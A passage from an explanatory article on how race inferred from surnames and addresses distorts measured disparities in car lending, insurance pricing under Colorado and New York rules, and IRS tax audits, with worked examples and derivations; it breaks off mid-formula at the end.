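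There are reasons to doubt that they were equally large. BISG overcounts Black mortgage applicants mainly because it relies on census tables for the whole population, and mortgage applicants are whiter than the population. In 2012 survey figures that Baines and Courchane cite, Black households were 13% of all households but made 6% of new-car purchases on credit and 14.4% of used-car purchases on credit. BISG would therefore tend to overcount Black buyers of new cars but not of used ones. Also, the mortgage comparison did not adjust for credit risk, whereas the agencies removed Ally's risk-based rate before comparing borrowers. The 87% therefore can't be used to correct the Ally figures, although it does show that the CFPB's method can nearly double a gap.

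Baines and Courchane also raised an objection that would apply even if everyone's race were known. Suppose one dealer adds 2 percentage points to every customer's interest rate, another adds 1, and minority customers mostly go to the first. Neither dealer treats customers differently by race, but the lender's combined loans show a racial gap. Baines and Courchane consider such a gap misleading. A regulator could answer that it is disparate impact, because the lender's neutral policy of letting dealers set their own mark-ups has an unequal effect.

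*Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, criticized both the CFPB's statistics and its legal theory. It called the agency's method "prone to significant error", according to NAFCU's *House Republicans find CFPB's handling of auto lenders flawed* (2015). The staff also argued that Congress had never written disparate impact into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The report compares the wording of several statutes. Employment law forbids practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and housing law forbids making a home "otherwise ... unavailable" because of race. The staff found no similar phrase about effects in the credit act. If they were right, a gap across a lender's whole portfolio was not by itself a violation, however accurately it was measured.

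Later research gives some support to the CFPB's factual claims. A 2023 article from the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports racial disparities in dealer-arranged car loans in the CFPB's own data. After testing other explanations, its author concluded that racial animus among dealers was the likely reason Black borrowers paid higher rates. But the author, like the CFPB, inferred race from surnames and locations, so the study cannot show how much the inference distorts the measured gap.

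### Why the same probabilities give different gaps

Chen and colleagues report that Zhang (2018), like Baines and Courchane, found that inferred race exaggerates gaps. Zhang's paper, *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, also used mortgage data. The pattern is surprising because random labelling errors mix the groups together and should make them look more alike, and nobody had explained it. Chen and colleagues showed that the measured gap can be too large or too small, depending on how the auditor uses the probabilities and on how outcomes vary within and between neighbourhoods.

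A hypothetical car lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of three areas, all from Black or White people. Within each area, its approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants.

| Area | Black share | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| Centre | 60% | 70% | 60% | 64% |
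| South | 90% | 50% | 40% | 41% |

The auditor can see only the Black share and the overall rate, so they assign everyone in North a 10% probability of being Black, everyone in Centre 60%, and everyone in South 90%. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they produce four different gaps, depending on the method.

| Method | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
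| True race | 75.0% | 49.4% | 25.6 |
| Weighted estimator | 72.0% | 52.0% | 20.0 |
| 50% cut-off | 79.0% | 52.5% | 26.5 |
| 80% cut-off | 79.0% | 41.0% | 38.0 |
| Regression on the probabilities | 85.7% | 40.0% | 45.7 |

**The weighted estimator.** This method counts each applicant partly as Black and partly as White. Let *A* be a person's true group, *Y* the outcome and *Z* the proxies, here the area. Chen and colleagues proved that, in a large sample, the error in the estimated average for group *a* is

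$$\hat{\mu}_W(a)-\mu(a)\;\to\;-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=a\},\,Y\mid Z)\right]}{P(A=a)}.$$

The term **1**{*A* = *a*} equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Its covariance with *Y*, given *Z*, is positive if members do better than other people with the same proxy values, and negative if they do worse. The formula averages this covariance over all values of the proxies and divides by the group's share of the population.

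With two groups, the covariance in an area is the White share times the Black share times the difference between their approval rates. For White applicants, this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 in North, 0.024 in Centre and 0.009 in South, an average of 0.014. Dividing that by the White share of all applicants, 0.467, gives 0.03, so the weighted estimate for White applicants is 3 points too low, at 72% instead of 75%. By the same calculation, the estimate for Black applicants is 2.6 points too high.

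The weighted method can misstate the gap because it gives White and Black residents of an area the same approval rate, the area's average. It understates the gap if White applicants are approved more often than Black applicants with the same proxies, and overstates it if they are approved less often. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves a higher share of the disadvantaged group than of the advantaged group in each neighbourhood, but most of the disadvantaged group live in the poorer neighbourhood, where approvals are rarer. The true gap is 10 points, and the weighted estimate is about 18.

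The weighted estimate is exactly right if people with the same proxies have the same chance of approval whatever their race. An automated system meets this condition if the auditor's proxies include every input the system uses and the probabilities of race account for all of them. But discrimination by a person who can see the customer, such as a car dealer, creates differences between people with the same proxies, and the weighted estimator leaves those differences out. BISG understated the gap in the Lendio study for the same reason. The researchers there drew labels at random, which on average gives the same result as weighting.

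**The threshold rule.** A cut-off introduces two errors, because it includes some people who don't belong to the group and leaves out some who do. Chen and colleagues give a formula with three terms, which simplifies for two groups to

$$\text{error}=(1-\text{precision})(m_{\text{wrong}}-m_{\text{right}})-(1-\text{recall})(m_{\text{missed}}-m_{\text{right}}).$$

The *m* terms are the average outcomes for people wrongly given the label, members correctly given it, and members the rule missed. At an 80% cut-off, the auditor labels everyone in South as Black, including 100 White applicants, whose 50% approval rate raises the estimate by 1 point. But the auditor misses the 700 Black applicants in North and Centre, whose approval rate is 61%, against 40% for Black applicants in South. Leaving them out lowers the estimate by 9.4 points. With both errors, the estimated Black approval rate is 41%,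 while the true rate is 49.4%.

Something similar happens with real borrowers, because BISG relies mainly on neighbourhood to distinguish Black from White applicants. Baines and Courchane found that an 80% cut-off missed 98% of Black mortgage applicants in census tracts that were less than 10% Black. The cut-off also missed a larger share of Black applicants as incomes and credit scores rose. Lenders would therefore be more likely to refuse the people left in the sample, or charge them more, whatever their race.

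Changing the cut-off changes who is in the sample. With a 50% cut-off, the auditor of the invented lender also labels everyone in Centre as Black, and the measured gap falls from 38 points to 26.5. This is close to the true gap only because the auditor now wrongly counts 400 White applicants from Centre as Black, and their high approval rate offsets most of the remaining error. With different approval rates, the same cut-off could produce a gap far from the true one.

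Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records leave out names, so the researchers inferred race from the census tract alone. The threshold rule overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, generally by more at higher cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants the rule excluded from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimator understated both gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian applicants, who are less segregated, the threshold rule erred in both directions and the weighted estimate was only slightly too low.

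The CFPB was therefore right to distrust cut-offs, but it worried that they would shrink the gaps, and here they made them larger. Chen and colleagues expect BISG with a cut-off to overstate gaps for largely the same reason, since it also relies on location.

### Which error applied to Ally

The agencies ran a regression on the probabilities instead of using either method. For the invented lender, this gives the largest gap. No area there is entirely White or entirely Black, so the regression extends the trend between areas to hypothetical ones that are. It therefore treats the whole difference between North and South as an effect of race, although much of that difference would remain if everyone were White.

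This kind of regression gives the right gap if the probabilities are calibrated and names and addresses are related to the outcome only through race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) describes a simulation by Pace (2021) that tested the second condition. The regression appeared to measure the gap correctly when a lender charged a fee based directly on race, but the error was substantial when the fee depended on the neighbourhood's median income.

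Whether the CFPB overestimated the gap at Ally depends on how dealers set prices. If they charged Black customers more wherever those customers lived, the estimate could be about right. If dealers in poorer, mostly Black areas charged everyone more, it was probably too high. Both probably happened, and Ally's records cannot separate them because they do not include race. The test by Baines and Courchane makes an overestimate plausible, but no one has shown how large any overestimate was.

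Fisher and colleagues propose keeping the regression but making its assumption easier to satisfy. They infer race from surnames alone, so that differences between neighbourhoods cannot distort the result, and adjust the starting probabilities for each applicant's income. In a partly simulated test based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 2.2 percentage points with their method, compared with 10.6 for the weighted estimator using ordinary probabilities.

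All three work for Stratyfy, a software vendor. The comparison changes the probabilities as well as the estimator, so it can't show that the regression alone caused the improvement. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the address also makes the estimates less precise. The assumption could still fail if different surnames within a group go with different incomes, as Korean and Vietnamese surnames might among Asian Americans. An auditor who doesn't want to make such an assumption can still calculate upper and lower limits for the gap.

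### The law after July 2026

*Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part III* (2017), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, argued again that the text of the credit act does not cover disparate impact. In 2018 Congress struck down the CFPB's bulletin to car lenders on how the act applied to mark-ups, but it left the act unchanged and so did not settle the legal argument over Ally.

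The CFPB now agrees, and on 22 April 2026 it amended Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, according to a notice on its *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank* page. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. It followed an executive order of April 2025 that made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible.

Under the amended rule, a gap like the one at Ally is no longer a violation in itself. The CFPB would have to show that someone treated borrowers differently because of their race. Inferred race could still help, since a gap between otherwise similar borrowers may indicate unequal treatment. Fisher and colleagues note that federal examination guidelines tell examiners to consider proxies for this purpose when a lender does not record race. The ban on asking car borrowers their race remains, so auditors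 still have to infer it.

A regulation also does not determine how a court will interpret the act. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so a borrower can still argue in court that the credit act covers disparate impact. House staff had marked this point as uncertain in their 2015 comparison of statutes.

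Disparate-impact claims have a firmer basis in housing law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers them, and the CFPB's amendment does not affect that act. Mortgage lenders can therefore still be liable for a neutral policy with unequal effects, and they are also the lenders who already have to record race. State anti-discrimination laws also remain in force, but whether they apply to a car lender's neutral pricing policy depends on each law's wording and how the state's courts interpret it.

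## Insurance prices: inferred race in a regression

Insurance in the United States is mostly regulated by the states, so the CFPB's change of position on disparate impact has little effect on it. In July 2021 Colorado enacted *Senate Bill 21-169*, which forbids insurers to use outside data about consumers, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Outside data includes credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and social media activity. The act requires the state's insurance commissioner to write testing rules, but it does not require insurers to ask customers their race, so an insurer that doesn't ask has to infer it.

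An insurer breaks this law only if its outside data correlates with race and leads to a disproportionately bad outcome for a group, and that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. A racial gap alone is not enough. An insurer could presumably defend charging a group more by showing that the group's claims cost more. The act gives no figure for what is reasonable.

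### Colorado's draft test

In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a test for life insurers in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. Any life insurer that uses outside data would have to infer the race of all its applicants with BIFSG, using four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White. Each year the insurer would then run two regressions, which estimate how outcomes differ between the groups while holding certain other facts, called controls, equal. The draft allows five controls: the type of policy, the amount insured, age, sex and tobacco use.

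The first regression compares approval rates. Testing continues only if a minority group's rate differs from the White rate by more than chance would readily explain (a p-value below 0.05) and by at least five percentage points. The second regression compares premiums per $1,000 of cover. The insurer must investigate further only if the difference is statistically significant and the premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies.

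An insurer that fails either test must find out which variables are responsible. It models its decisions using every variable it has, then adds inferred race and checks whether the coefficients (weights) on the other variables change. If the coefficient on any outside variable changes, the draft classifies that variable as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem.

This last step has a serious flaw: the draft sets no minimum size for the change. Adding a variable to a regression nearly always moves the other coefficients slightly. In logistic regression, which the draft prescribes for approvals, they usually move even if the new variable is unrelated to the others. Read literally, the rule would fail almost every outside variable. The step also leaves out losses and costs, which are part of the act's definition of unfair discrimination.

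The draft's earlier steps also do not specify how to convert BIFSG's probabilities into the yes or no that the regressions need for each group. Two insurers with identical customers could therefore get different results if one assigned each customer to the most probable group and the other used an 80% cut-off.

The American Council of Life Insurers, the life insurers' trade association, presented its own version in June 2024. As Xin and colleagues describe it, insurers could choose their controls more freely and use BISG or another approved method instead of BIFSG. They would also control for the model's own output when comparing groups. This last change would make the test much weaker, because it would detect only differences that the model's output does not already contain. If a risk score gives Black applicants worse results and the insurer follows the score exactly, Black and White applicants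 with the same score receive the same treatment, and the test finds no gap.

Colorado has adopted neither version. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended its rules on managing models from life insurers to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025. It requires insurers to describe their testing for unfair discrimination, under requirements the Division has yet to set. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division let life insurers omit this description from their 2024 and 2025 reports but expected it in later ones. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026 and dropped that deadline. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, all three kinds of insurer may now omit the description until the Division adopts a testing rule.

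It is uncertain whether such a rule would still prescribe BIFSG. The law firm Debevoise objects in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) that the method would introduce a significant error rate into the analysis.

### What New York allows

New York lets insurers choose the method. Its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024, according to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data by Insurers* (2024). The letter sets out the department's expectations for insurers that use AI or outside data to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Newsday reported that insurers should not use such a system until they have assessed it for unfair discrimination between people in similar situations. If the assessment finds a disproportionate impact on a group, the insurer must look for a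 less biased alternative. The letter applies to about 1,960 companies.

The department doesn't expect insurers to collect race for this purpose. They may use data they already have, or infer race "using accepted statistical methodologies", as Xin and colleagues quote the letter. The letter therefore permits BIFSG without requiring it, so an insurer could try several methods and report the one that gives the smallest gap.

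In December 2025 testimony, the New York State Department of Financial Services (2025) described the letter as a way to share its expectations and protect consumers through existing laws. Those expectations still stand, but New York has not set a fixed test. Colorado does have a detailed test, though no insurer is required to run it.

### Testing the test on North Carolina drivers

Xin and colleagues examined how wrong race labels affect a regression like Colorado's. They used North Carolina's voter register, which records self-reported race, to select 1,851,858 licensed drivers in the 100 postcodes with the most voters. They had no record of what these people paid for car insurance, so they gave each one the average monthly premium listed on CarInsurance.com for their postcode, age and sex. The quotes assume a clean driving record, good credit and the minimum legal cover for a 2017 Honda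 Accord. Two people of the same age and sex in the same postcode therefore have the same premium in the data, whatever their race.

The researchers then labelled everyone with BIFSG and the highest-probability rule. Each row below covers the people who received one label and shows their true groups.

| Label | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Total labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
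| Asian | 17,907 | 448 | 380 | 6,298 | 1,815 | 26,848 |
| Black | 1,836 | 280,480 | 3,983 | 11,346 | 82,036 | 379,681 |
| Hispanic | 1,087 | 2,765 | 74,506 | 6,997 | 15,313 | 100,668 |
| Other | 4,089 | 10,060 | 2,496 | 7,327 | 12,737 | 36,709 |
| White | 6,533 | 140,072 | 12,409 | 22,671 | 1,126,267 | 1,307,952 |
| **True total** | 31,452 | 433,825 | 93,774 | 54,639 | 1,238,168 | 1,851,858 |

Xin and colleagues report an "accuracy" of 73.9% for Black voters, but this figure is precision, meaning that 280,480 of the 379,681 people BIFSG labelled Black were Black. There were 433,825 Black voters in all, so recall was only 65%. BIFSG labelled nearly a third of Black voters White. For White voters, recall was higher than precision, at 91% compared with 86%.

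They also describe the errors between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but 140,072 Black voters were labelled White, 71% more than the 82,036 White voters labelled Black. The labels undercount Black voters by 12% overall.

### How mixing shrinks a gap

A regression on group labels alone, with no controls, simply calculates the average premium of the people with each label. Let β<sub>k</sub> be the true average premium of group *k*, measured as the difference from the true White average. Let *n*<sub>k→j</sub> be the number of people from group *k* who receive label *j*. Each person's premium is their own group's average plus a personal deviation from it. Adding up the premiums of everyone labelled *j* and dividing by their number gives

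$$\tilde{\beta}_j=\frac{\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k}{\sum_k n_{k\to j}}+\bar{\varepsilon}_j,$$

where the last term is the average personal deviation among people with that label. If mislabelled people pay the same on average as the rest of their true group, this term is zero. What remains is a mixture of the true group averages, weighted by who received the label.

The weights come from the error table. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.655 a month higher than White voters'. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and they contribute 0.739 × $2.655 = $1.961 to the average. The 21.6% who were White contribute nothing because White voters are the baseline, and the other three groups add $0.123, for a total of $2.084.

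The group labeled White is mixed too, and 10.7% of its members were Black. Together with the smaller groups, they raise its average to 0.372 above the true White level. Mixing alone therefore gives a Black–White gap of 2.084 − 0.372 = 1.712, about 36% too small, even though 81% of all the labels were correct.

With only two groups, the formula simplifies to the true gap multiplied by the difference between the Black share of people labelled Black and the Black share of people labelled White. Here that difference is 73.9% − 10.7%, or about 63%, close to the full result. An auditor needs these two shares to work out how much mixing has shrunk a gap, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute.

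Xin and colleagues also prove that mixing reduces the overall spread of the predicted premiums if the errors are balanced, with as many people moving from Black to White as from White to Black. The North Carolina errors aren't balanced, but the conclusion still largely holds, because averages within labels can never be more spread out than the values they average. Mixing therefore cannot increase the overall spread. It could still widen the gap between two particular groups if one label took in many people from a third group with much higher premiums.

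### Why the measured gap grew

When Xin and colleagues ran the regression on the actual premiums, they estimated a Black–White gap of $3.421 a month, 29% larger than the true gap of $2.655. The table gives each group's gap with White voters in dollars a month.

| Group | True gap | Mixing alone | Inferred race | True gap, same age and sex | Inferred race, same age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
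| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 | 1.399 | 1.385 |
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 | 2.550 | 3.263 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 | 1.494 | 1.511 |
| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 | 1.762 | 1.768 |

The difference between 3.421 and 1.712 comes from the last term in the formula. People labelled Black had higher premiums, relative to others in their true group, than people labelled White did. With 1.85 million voters, a difference of $1.71 is too large to be due to chance.

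An invented example shows how this happens. Two postcodes have 1,000 drivers each. East is 80% Black and everyone there pays $40, while West is 20% Black and everyone pays $30. Black drivers pay $38 on average and White drivers $32, a true gap of $6. An auditor labels everyone in East Black and everyone in West White. If the mislabelled drivers paid the average price for their race, the measured gap would shrink to $3.60. Instead the auditor measures $10, because the White drivers labelled Black all pay the higher price and the Black drivers labelled White all pay the lower one.

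BIFSG also uses names, so its errors are less extreme, but they follow the same pattern. Xin and colleagues compared the labelled and true numbers of Black voters in each of the 100 postcodes. For every 100 Black voters a postcode had beyond its proportional share, the labelled count minus the true count rose by about 22. (The paper defines the error as the true count minus the labelled count, but its reported averages fit only the reverse.) By this estimate, in a postcode of average size the labels undercount Black voters until they make up about 36% of the population and overcount them above that, which makes the state look more segregated than it is.

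Premiums followed the same geographic pattern, with Black voters having higher premiums where Black voters were concentrated and White voters having lower premiums where White voters were concentrated. After the researchers controlled for racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining labelling errors were still correlated with the remaining differences in premiums. This correlation is weaker evidence because it is based on 100 postcodes and is only just statistically significant for Black voters.

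Colorado's permitted controls would not have solved the problem. These car insurance data have no equivalent of tobacco use or policy type, but with age and sex held equal, the estimated Black–White gap was still 28% too large. The other three gaps came out within about 1% of the truth, even though only 20% of the people labelled "Other" belonged to that group. Mixing between groups shrank these gaps and location inflated them by about the same amount, so the errors happened to cancel, and the accurate results are not evidence that the labels were good.

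The way the researchers built the premiums makes this kind of inflation more likely, because prices in their data vary only by postcode, age and sex, and BIFSG relies partly on location. Real insurers also use credit history and driving records. If these lead to different prices for Black and White neighbours, inferred race will miss part of the difference, as BISG did for the small-business loans on Lendio. The 29% therefore can't be used to estimate the error at a real car insurer, let alone in the life insurance that Colorado's draft covers. Even with controls, inferred race can overstate or understate the difference, as it can with simple group averages.

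### Reading a pass or a fail

Under the Colorado draft, an insurer that passes can stop testing, but it may have passed only because errors in the labels hid a gap. If mixing were the only error and the labels were as good as North Carolina's, the true difference in approval rates between Black and White applicants would have to reach about 7.9 percentage points before the test showed five. The difference would probably have to be larger in Colorado, because Black people are a much smaller share of the population there and more of those labelled Black would belong to another group.

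A failing result can also be wrong. Suppose a regulator allowed a gap of up to $3 a month. The North Carolina drivers' true gap of $2.66 would pass, but the inferred gap of $3.42, though in the right direction, would fail.

The significance test doesn't correct either mistake. A p-value accounts for chance variation between samples, but it is calculated as if the labels were correct. A large insurer could therefore report a precise but wrong estimate. At a small insurer, the same labels could keep the test from detecting a real difference.

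Even an exact measurement would not settle the legal question. The first two regressions in the draft do not control for medical history, which life insurers may use, so differences in health, rather than outside data, could explain a gap in approvals. A regulator would still have to compare the gap with losses and costs. A test on inferred race gives the regulator reason to investigate an insurer that fails, but weak grounds for ending an investigation of one that passes. Xin and colleagues likewise recommend treating such tests as diagnostic, not as definitive measures of discrimination.

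Insurers could also game the test, because Colorado's draft would have them label their own applicants every year. An insurer would then know exactly which people count as Black in the test, and could use this to game the measure as the lenders did in the simulation by Greenwald and colleagues. In the car-loan cases, by contrast, the government inferred race after the lender had set its prices. Outsiders would find gaming by insurers hard to detect because the insurers' documents are confidential under the act, although the commissioner may publish combined or anonymised data.

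A regulator could estimate the size and direction of the error from a sample of customers who had stated their race. The sample would show who was mislabeled and whether they paid more or less than the rest of their group. Statistical corrections also exist, but they require assumptions about that price difference. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the race data and link it to the insurer's records without showing it to the insurer. Someone would still have to ask customers their race, and enough of them would have to answer.

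## Tax audits: bounding and correcting the error

For the invented car lender, the weighted estimator understated the gap and the regression on the probabilities overstated it. When the two methods err in opposite directions, an auditor can report both figures and conclude that the true gap lies between them. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used this idea in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) to test whether the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers more often than others.

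An IRS audit is a check on one tax return. Most are done by mail. The IRS asks for documents, often holds back the refund until the case is closed, and generally refuses the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. The IRS does not record race, and legal restrictions kept the researchers from linking tax returns to the race data in census records. They instead used BIFSG to estimate race for about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited 780,000. Treasury economists did the steps that needed names and addresses, then passed anonymised results to the rest of the team.

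The weighted estimator gives an IRS audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression gives rates of 1.71% and 0.36%, a gap of 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were therefore between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers. Results were similar for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

### What the selection algorithm was looking for

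Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and number of children. It is "refundable", meaning that if the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the government pays out the difference. The IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim. But by the researchers' preferred breakdown, this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Some 70% of it comes from differences among the claimants themselves, where Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited. (Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%.)

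A program called the Dependent Database chose, without human review, about three quarters of the claimants the IRS audited. Race is not one of its inputs. To find out how it could still produce a racial gap in audits, Elzayn and colleagues used about 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random for research. Random audits show how much tax people underreport, including people an algorithm would not have selected. Using the claimants among these returns, the researchers simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants for audit, the actual rate.

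| How returns are ranked for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By credits wrongly claimed, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By credits wrongly claimed, if known exactly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By all underreported tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By all underreported tax, if known exactly | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on how the algorithm ranks returns. It selects more Black claimants if it ranks returns by wrongly claimed refundable credits, and fewer if it ranks them by total underreported tax.

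The two rankings prioritize different mistakes. About 27% of Black claimants' returns included a child who did not qualify, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns, according to the weighted estimator. Lower marriage rates among Black claimants probably contribute to this gap, because people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. The largest underpayments, however, come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. A ranking by credits puts them low because the credit has a maximum value, however much income they hide.

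Poor predictions made the gap larger. Ranking by predicted credit errors gave a gap of 1.75 points, while ranking by the actual errors gave 1.08. One likely reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check that a claimant is the child's parent. The father's name was missing for 54% of the children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others, so the IRS is less able to confirm from these records that a Black father is eligible. When the researchers removed six inputs that were unevenly distributed by race, their model performed about as well at the actual audit rate and produced a much smaller gap.

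This evidence about the real program is indirect, because the IRS keeps the program's details confidential, but it is fairly strong. Government documents describe the program's purpose as finding people who don't meet the rules for refundable credits, and the simulation with that target produces audit rates close to the actual ones for both groups.

The IRS has reasons for concentrating on the credit. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the share of credit payments that were improper rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and that an average audit of a recipient takes only five hours. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting all underreported tax would raise the yearly cost of these audits from about $13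 million to $134 million, but would also raise the tax they uncover from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. With a fixed number of examiners, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

Congress sets the rules for the credit but does not require the IRS to prioritize credit errors over other kinds. In 2023 the agency announced that it would study whether it could check more business deductions by mail, which would make the switch cheaper. The announcement did not change the target, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has changed since.

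### Deriving the range

Let *B* be 1 if a taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise, let *b* be the inferred probability that the taxpayer is Black, and let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audits the return. If the probabilities are calibrated, then in a large sample the true gap *D*, the weighted estimate *D*<sub>w</sub> and the regression slope *D*<sub>r</sub> are

$$D=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,B)}{\operatorname{Var}(B)},\qquad D_w=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,b)}{\operatorname{Var}(B)},\qquad D_r=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,b)}{\operatorname{Var}(b)}.$$

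To compare the first two, sort taxpayers by *b*. The covariance of *Y* and *B* has one part that arises among people with the same *b* and another that arises between people with different values of *b*. Because the probabilities are calibrated, the second part is simply Cov(*Y*, *b*). Dividing by Var(*B*) and rearranging gives

$$D_w=D-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,B\mid b)]}{\operatorname{Var}(B)}.$$

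For the regression, sort taxpayers by true race instead. The two groups' audit rates differ by *D*, and calibration makes the covariance of *B* and *b* equal to Var(*b*), so the part of Cov(*Y*, *b*) that arises between the groups is *D* × Var(*b*). The rest arises within them. Dividing by Var(*b*) gives

$$D_r=D+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,b\mid B)]}{\operatorname{Var}(b)}.$$

The covariance in the first result is positive if, among people with the same inferred probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The covariance in the second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher inferred probability more often. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low, the regression estimate is too high, and the true gap lies between them.

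Both are plausible here. Names and addresses don't fully capture differences in marriage and family structure, which affect audit risk, so audit rates should still differ by race among people with the same *b*. Some research also finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and over part of the income range, people with lower incomes are audited more often.

Suppose a tenth of taxpayers belong to a group, so Var(*B*) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If Cov(*b*, *Y*) = 0.0009 and Var(*b*) = 0.045, the weighted estimate is 0.0009/0.09, or 1 percentage point, and the regression estimate is 0.0009/0.045, or 2 percentage points. The weighted estimate always equals the regression slope multiplied by Var(*b*)/Var(*B*), which is one half here.

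That ratio measures how good the proxy is. A useless proxy gives everyone nearly the same probability, so Var(*b*) is close to zero. A perfect one gives only zeros and ones, so Var(*b*) equals Var(*B*) and the two estimates are equal. If better name data raised Var(*b*) to 0.078 and Cov(*b*, *Y*) to 0.00117, the range in the example would shrink to 1.3–1.5 points. In the tax data, the range widened from 0.81–1.34 points to 0.70–1.74 when Elzayn and colleagues dropped the names and inferred race from location alone.

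If the covariances have opposite signs, both estimates err in the same direction and the true value lies outside the range. This would happen with Chen and colleagues' example of a lender that favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, because the weighted estimator already overstates that lender's gap and the regression would overstate it further. The auditor could not detect the problem from their own file.

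### Checking the signs against voter records

To check the signs, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million tax returns to North Carolina's voter register, which records race. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant for taxpayers as a whole and for claimants of the credit. Registers from six other states gave similar results. Among people who did not claim the credit, the second covariance was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the regression may not give an upper limit for them.

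The matched records also allow a direct test of the range. After the researchers corrected the probabilities to fit North Carolina, the true gap there, about 0.8 points, fell between the two estimates of about 0.5 and 1.1.

That correction matters because the derivation assumes calibrated probabilities, and the original ones were somewhat too spread out. The researchers regressed recorded race on the inferred probability among the matched taxpayers and used the fitted line to adjust everyone's probability. Applied nationwide, the adjustment lowered the bottom of the range slightly, to 0.77 points, and raised the top from 1.34 to 1.62. The results still show that the IRS audited Black taxpayers much more often after every such change, but the limits of 2.9 and 4.7 are less exact than they look.

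### What proxies can establish on their own

The range for tax audits is narrow because the researchers had reason to assume the signs. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows what an auditor can learn without any such assumption. The auditor has two files but can't match people between them. One contains outcomes and proxies, such as a lender's decisions with names and addresses. The other, usually from the census, contains race and the same proxies.

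Suppose a postcode has 100 loan applicants, 40 of them Black and 60 White, and the lender approves 50. The files do not show how many of the 50 are Black. If none are, the approval rates are 0% for Black applicants and 83% for White applicants. If all 40 Black applicants were approved, the rates are 100% and 17%. The gap could be anything from 83 points in favour of White applicants to 83 points in favour of Black applicants.

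Now suppose the auditor uses surnames to divide the same people into two sets. The first has 36 Black and 4 White applicants, and the lender approves 10 of them. The second has 4 Black and 56 White applicants, and the lender approves 40. In the first set, between 6 and 10 of the approved applicants must be Black, because only 4 people there are White. In the second set, the number is between 0 and 4. The lender has therefore approved between 6 and 14 of the 40 Black applicants. The gap in approval rates is between 25 and 58 percentage points in favour of White applicants, so the auditor now knows its direction, though still not its exact size.

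In general, for people with proxy values *z*, the share who are both in group *a* and approved must satisfy

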